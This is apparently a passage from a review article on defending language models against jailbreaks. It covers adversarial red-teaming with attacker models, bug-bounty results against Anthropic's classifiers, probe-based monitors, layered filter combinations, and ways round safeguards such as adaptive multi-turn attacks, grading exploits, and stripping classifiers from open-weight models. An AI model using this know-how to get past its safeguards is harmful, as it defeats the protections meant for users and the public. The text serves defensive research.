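The unsafe answers seemed to come from behaviour the student had before its safety training. The researchers compared the student's internal state at the end of each answer with that of the same model before the training, and the two were more alike when the answer was unsafe. They then had the student write eight answers and kept the one whose internal state was least like the earlier model's. This cut the ASR by an average of 28–35%, depending on the test, compared with taking a single answer. Picking one of the eight at random made almost no difference. But the method also lowered scores by 7.6% on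 a maths test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test, and it requires eight answers to every request.

These student models learned from another model's reasoning, while OpenAI's models learned from their own, so the results may not apply to the o-series. But they do show that a model can learn to write about safety rules and still keep some of its earlier unsafe behaviour.

### Training against automated attackers

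Deliberative alignment teaches a model the rules, but attackers look for prompts that make it misapply them. In adversarial training, the developer finds such prompts first and trains the model to resist them. This works poorly if the prompts are all alike, because the model may learn to recognise only that one trick. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier automated attackers usually produced either varied or effective attacks, but rarely both. Their method at OpenAI first generated a wide range of attack goals, so that the attacker model could not keep repeating one successful attack.

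OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which the company trained an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defender models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure. A defender earned one when it resisted the attack and still completed its original task, so it could not succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI used as much computing power on this as on some of its largest training runs after pretraining. It keeps GPT-Red private because the model would also be useful to criminals.

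GPT-Red's published results concern prompt injection. In one set of scenarios it had not trained on, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure partly measures how well the model learned to resist one attacker.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists jailbreaks without OpenAI's external safeguards. One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, to check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attackers. Astra refused most of the prompts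 and did better than its predecessors.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's fixed tests probably exaggerate this kind of improvement because of how they were built. If two models each fell for 10% of all possible attacks and their weaknesses were unrelated, a test made up only of attacks that beat the older model would give it a refusal rate of 0% and the newer one a rate of 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI warns that its earlier models should be expected to score low on the fixed tests in the system card. It doesn't say whether the 91.5% comes from the same prompts, but if it does, the figure is better evidence about Astra itself than about the size of the improvement. Holding back an attacker from training doesn't remove the bias, because that attacker also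 targeted earlier models.

A second test in the system card avoids much of this problem. Its attackers hold a conversation with the model, study its replies and change their approach, so they can look for weaknesses specific to Astra. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training too, and says they differed considerably from the ones it had trained against. Each attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If the attempts were independent, a model that resisted 91.5% of them would have a 41% chance of resisting all ten in a ten-attempt test, and one that resisted 59% would have a 0.5% chance. These chances are illustrations, not OpenAI's results, but they show why a large improvement per attempt can still leave a model exposed to an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI reports that Astra also beat its predecessors on this test.

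Sol and Astra are both reasoning models, so the ability to reason alone doesn't explain the difference between them. OpenAI attributes the difference to new robustness training. A month before Astra's release, the company said it ran its safety tests at its lowest reasoning settings. If it did the same for Astra, longer thinking can't explain much of the gain either. But Astra is also a more capable model, and OpenAI has not published a version without the new training for comparison.

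OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra also refuses harmless requests less often than Sol did. For users the company considers high-risk, Astra refuses more requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. These users may include honest security researchers, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch.

### Safety classifiers

A classifier outside the model can block a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has overcome the model's refusals. The best-documented system is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Its development began with a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. The list might allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid advice on buying restricted ones.

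A model without safety training then wrote many requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. The team translated and reworded them, and disguised some in the style of known jailbreaks, to teach the classifiers to recognise the same subject in different wording. They also added attacks written by another model, and harmless text to limit false alarms. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model, much as Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after Amazon's report.

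The system has one classifier for requests and another for answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through. This lets users see text as the model writes it, but if the classifier stops an answer late, they have already seen the beginning.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. They submitted 113 reports of jailbreaks, but none got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as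 the unrestricted model's, the most successful participant got six, counting all of that person's reports together.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate no commercial service could accept. The test probably understates the prototype's strength, because participants learned which answers had passed, and many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading instead of defeating the safeguards.

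Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer separately, using a random sample of the participants' prompts.

| Protection | ASR |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | 16% |
| Claude with its usual refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and the request classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers provided nearly all the protection here. Refusal training may have been more effective than it looks, because participants had to get past the refusals to earn anything and would have worded their prompts to avoid them. The starting rate is low because many participants changed the meaning of the questions, so even an unrestricted model often gave them nothing harmful.

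Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation and covered chemical weapons. In an automated test, it cut the ASR from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude's ordinary traffic, which was not a statistically significant increase in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so people who work in a restricted field can face more refusals than the average indicates.

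Skilled attackers have still found ways past such classifiers, as both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge.

### Cheaper classifiers

Running a second language model on every conversation takes a lot of compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount needed in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate checks with one classifier that judges the answer together with the request, because an answer's meaning can depend on the question. This was safer but used more compute. They then put a small classifier in front that passed only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The small classifier can't block anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

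In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on Claude's internal state, like the probes that researchers use to study refusals. The model already computes this state to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. Because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, the combined score was more accurate than either alone.

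The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
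| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the evidence that the last system is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on testers finding only one serious jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the first, the expected number would have been 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems are also hard to compare because they protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during the project.

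Anthropic says the new refusal rate is much lower than its original system's 0.38%. The table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, but this comparison is probably fairer because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with newer settings.

### Combining defences

Anthropic's tests cover one company's system, while Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 publicly known defences, alone and in combination, against 19 attacks. They gave attacks of the same type the same number of tries and counted an attack on a request as successful if any try worked. They also measured how much each defence reduced the quality of answers to normal requests.

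No defence was best at everything. WildGuard, an open model that checked each request, was the strongest single filter and cut the ASR by 80% on average. A perplexity filter, which looks for gibberish, cut it by only 19% and reduced answer quality almost as much. Adding safety reminders or similar text to the prompt cut the ASR by at most 31%. The table shows the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the system refused when each combination protected GPT-5.4-mini. Without the defences, none was blocked.

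| Combination | Cut in ASR | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request filters, a safety reminder and three answer filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 7.6% |
| Two request filters and two answer filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 8.0% |
| Two request filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 1.2% |

Layers help most when they miss different attacks. In the second combination, the request filters alone cut the ASR by 82.3% and the answer filters alone by 83.7%, so 17.7% and 16.3% of the successes remained. If the two layers made unrelated mistakes, the share getting through both would be roughly

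0.177 × 0.163 ≈ 2.9%

The measured share was 5.4%, almost twice as much, which suggests that some attacks get past both layers. The estimate is rough because it uses averages over several attacks and the attackers had many tries. But it is a reason not to multiply the success rates of separate safeguards to estimate a system's safety.

The first three columns come from tests on older models, including GPT-3.5. The combinations also worked on GPT-5.4-mini and a small Gemini model, where they cut the ASR by 85–100%. The study tested only single-message attacks that worked on unprotected models, and none was designed to beat these particular filters. An attacker who knew about the filters would probably do better. Luo and Han also turned reasoning off, so none of the reduction came from thinking.

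### Where the gains come from

The table lists the experiments that come closest to separating the causes, which differ in what they changed. The first row comes from human testers who attacked o1-preview at several thinking levels.

| Comparison | What changed | Attacks that succeeded, or unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, lowest and highest thinking levels | Only the amount of thinking | 9.1% → 4.4% per attempt |
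| GPT-4o and o1, harder harmful requests | Reasoning, safety training and the model itself | 28.7% → 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks | Robustness training and the model itself | 41% → 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without classifiers | Only the outside checks | 14% → 0.5% |

Thinking alone halved the attack success rate, while outside classifiers cut it by a factor of 28. These factors can't rank the methods exactly, because each row uses different attacks. But the model with the classifiers does not write a long thinking trace, so a system can become much harder to jailbreak without reasoning.

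The benefits of reasoning and safety training are hard to separate. Deliberative alignment teaches a model how to use its reasoning trace, so the trace may be of little use without the training, and the training may help less if the model can't reason before it answers. A clean test would be to teach the same rules to two copies of a model and let only one reason. Kim and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with a small model, and their results favoured combining reasoning with reinforcement learning, but no developer has published a similar comparison for a frontier model.

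### What remains when the weights are public

Each layer's protection also depends on who controls the model. The table compares what each layer protects against, its drawbacks and who can remove it.

| Layer | Protects against | Main cost | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to reason about rules | Disguised requests that the model can decode and that a rule covers | Training, and extra text before answers | Anyone who can retrain the weights |
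| Adversarial training | Attacks similar to those the developer's attackers found | A great deal of computing power for training | Anyone who can retrain the weights |
| Classifiers and probes | Harmful content on chosen subjects, even if the model complies | Computing power for each request, and false alarms | Whoever runs the model |
| Account checks and bans | Repeated attempts by the same person | Monitoring, and extra restrictions on some honest users | The company that hosts the model |

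The protection a model gains from training remains when its developer publishes the weights. Results for GPT-OSS 120B showed that this protection can be substantial as long as nobody alters the model. OpenAI's worst-case scoring is more relevant to models with published weights, because an attacker working in private has no fixed budget and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

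Classifiers and probes are separate from the model, so a user who downloads the model can run it without them. DeepSeek's tests of R1 with and without its outside check show how much this can matter. Account checks don't apply to a downloaded model, because it has no accounts.

Outside checks are still useful to a business that runs an open-weight model for its customers. Luo and Han's lightest combination uses public filters with about 7 billion parameters in total, small enough to run alongside a much larger model. It protects the business from its customers' jailbreaks, but it doesn't stop people from jailbreaking a copy of the model that they download and run themselves.
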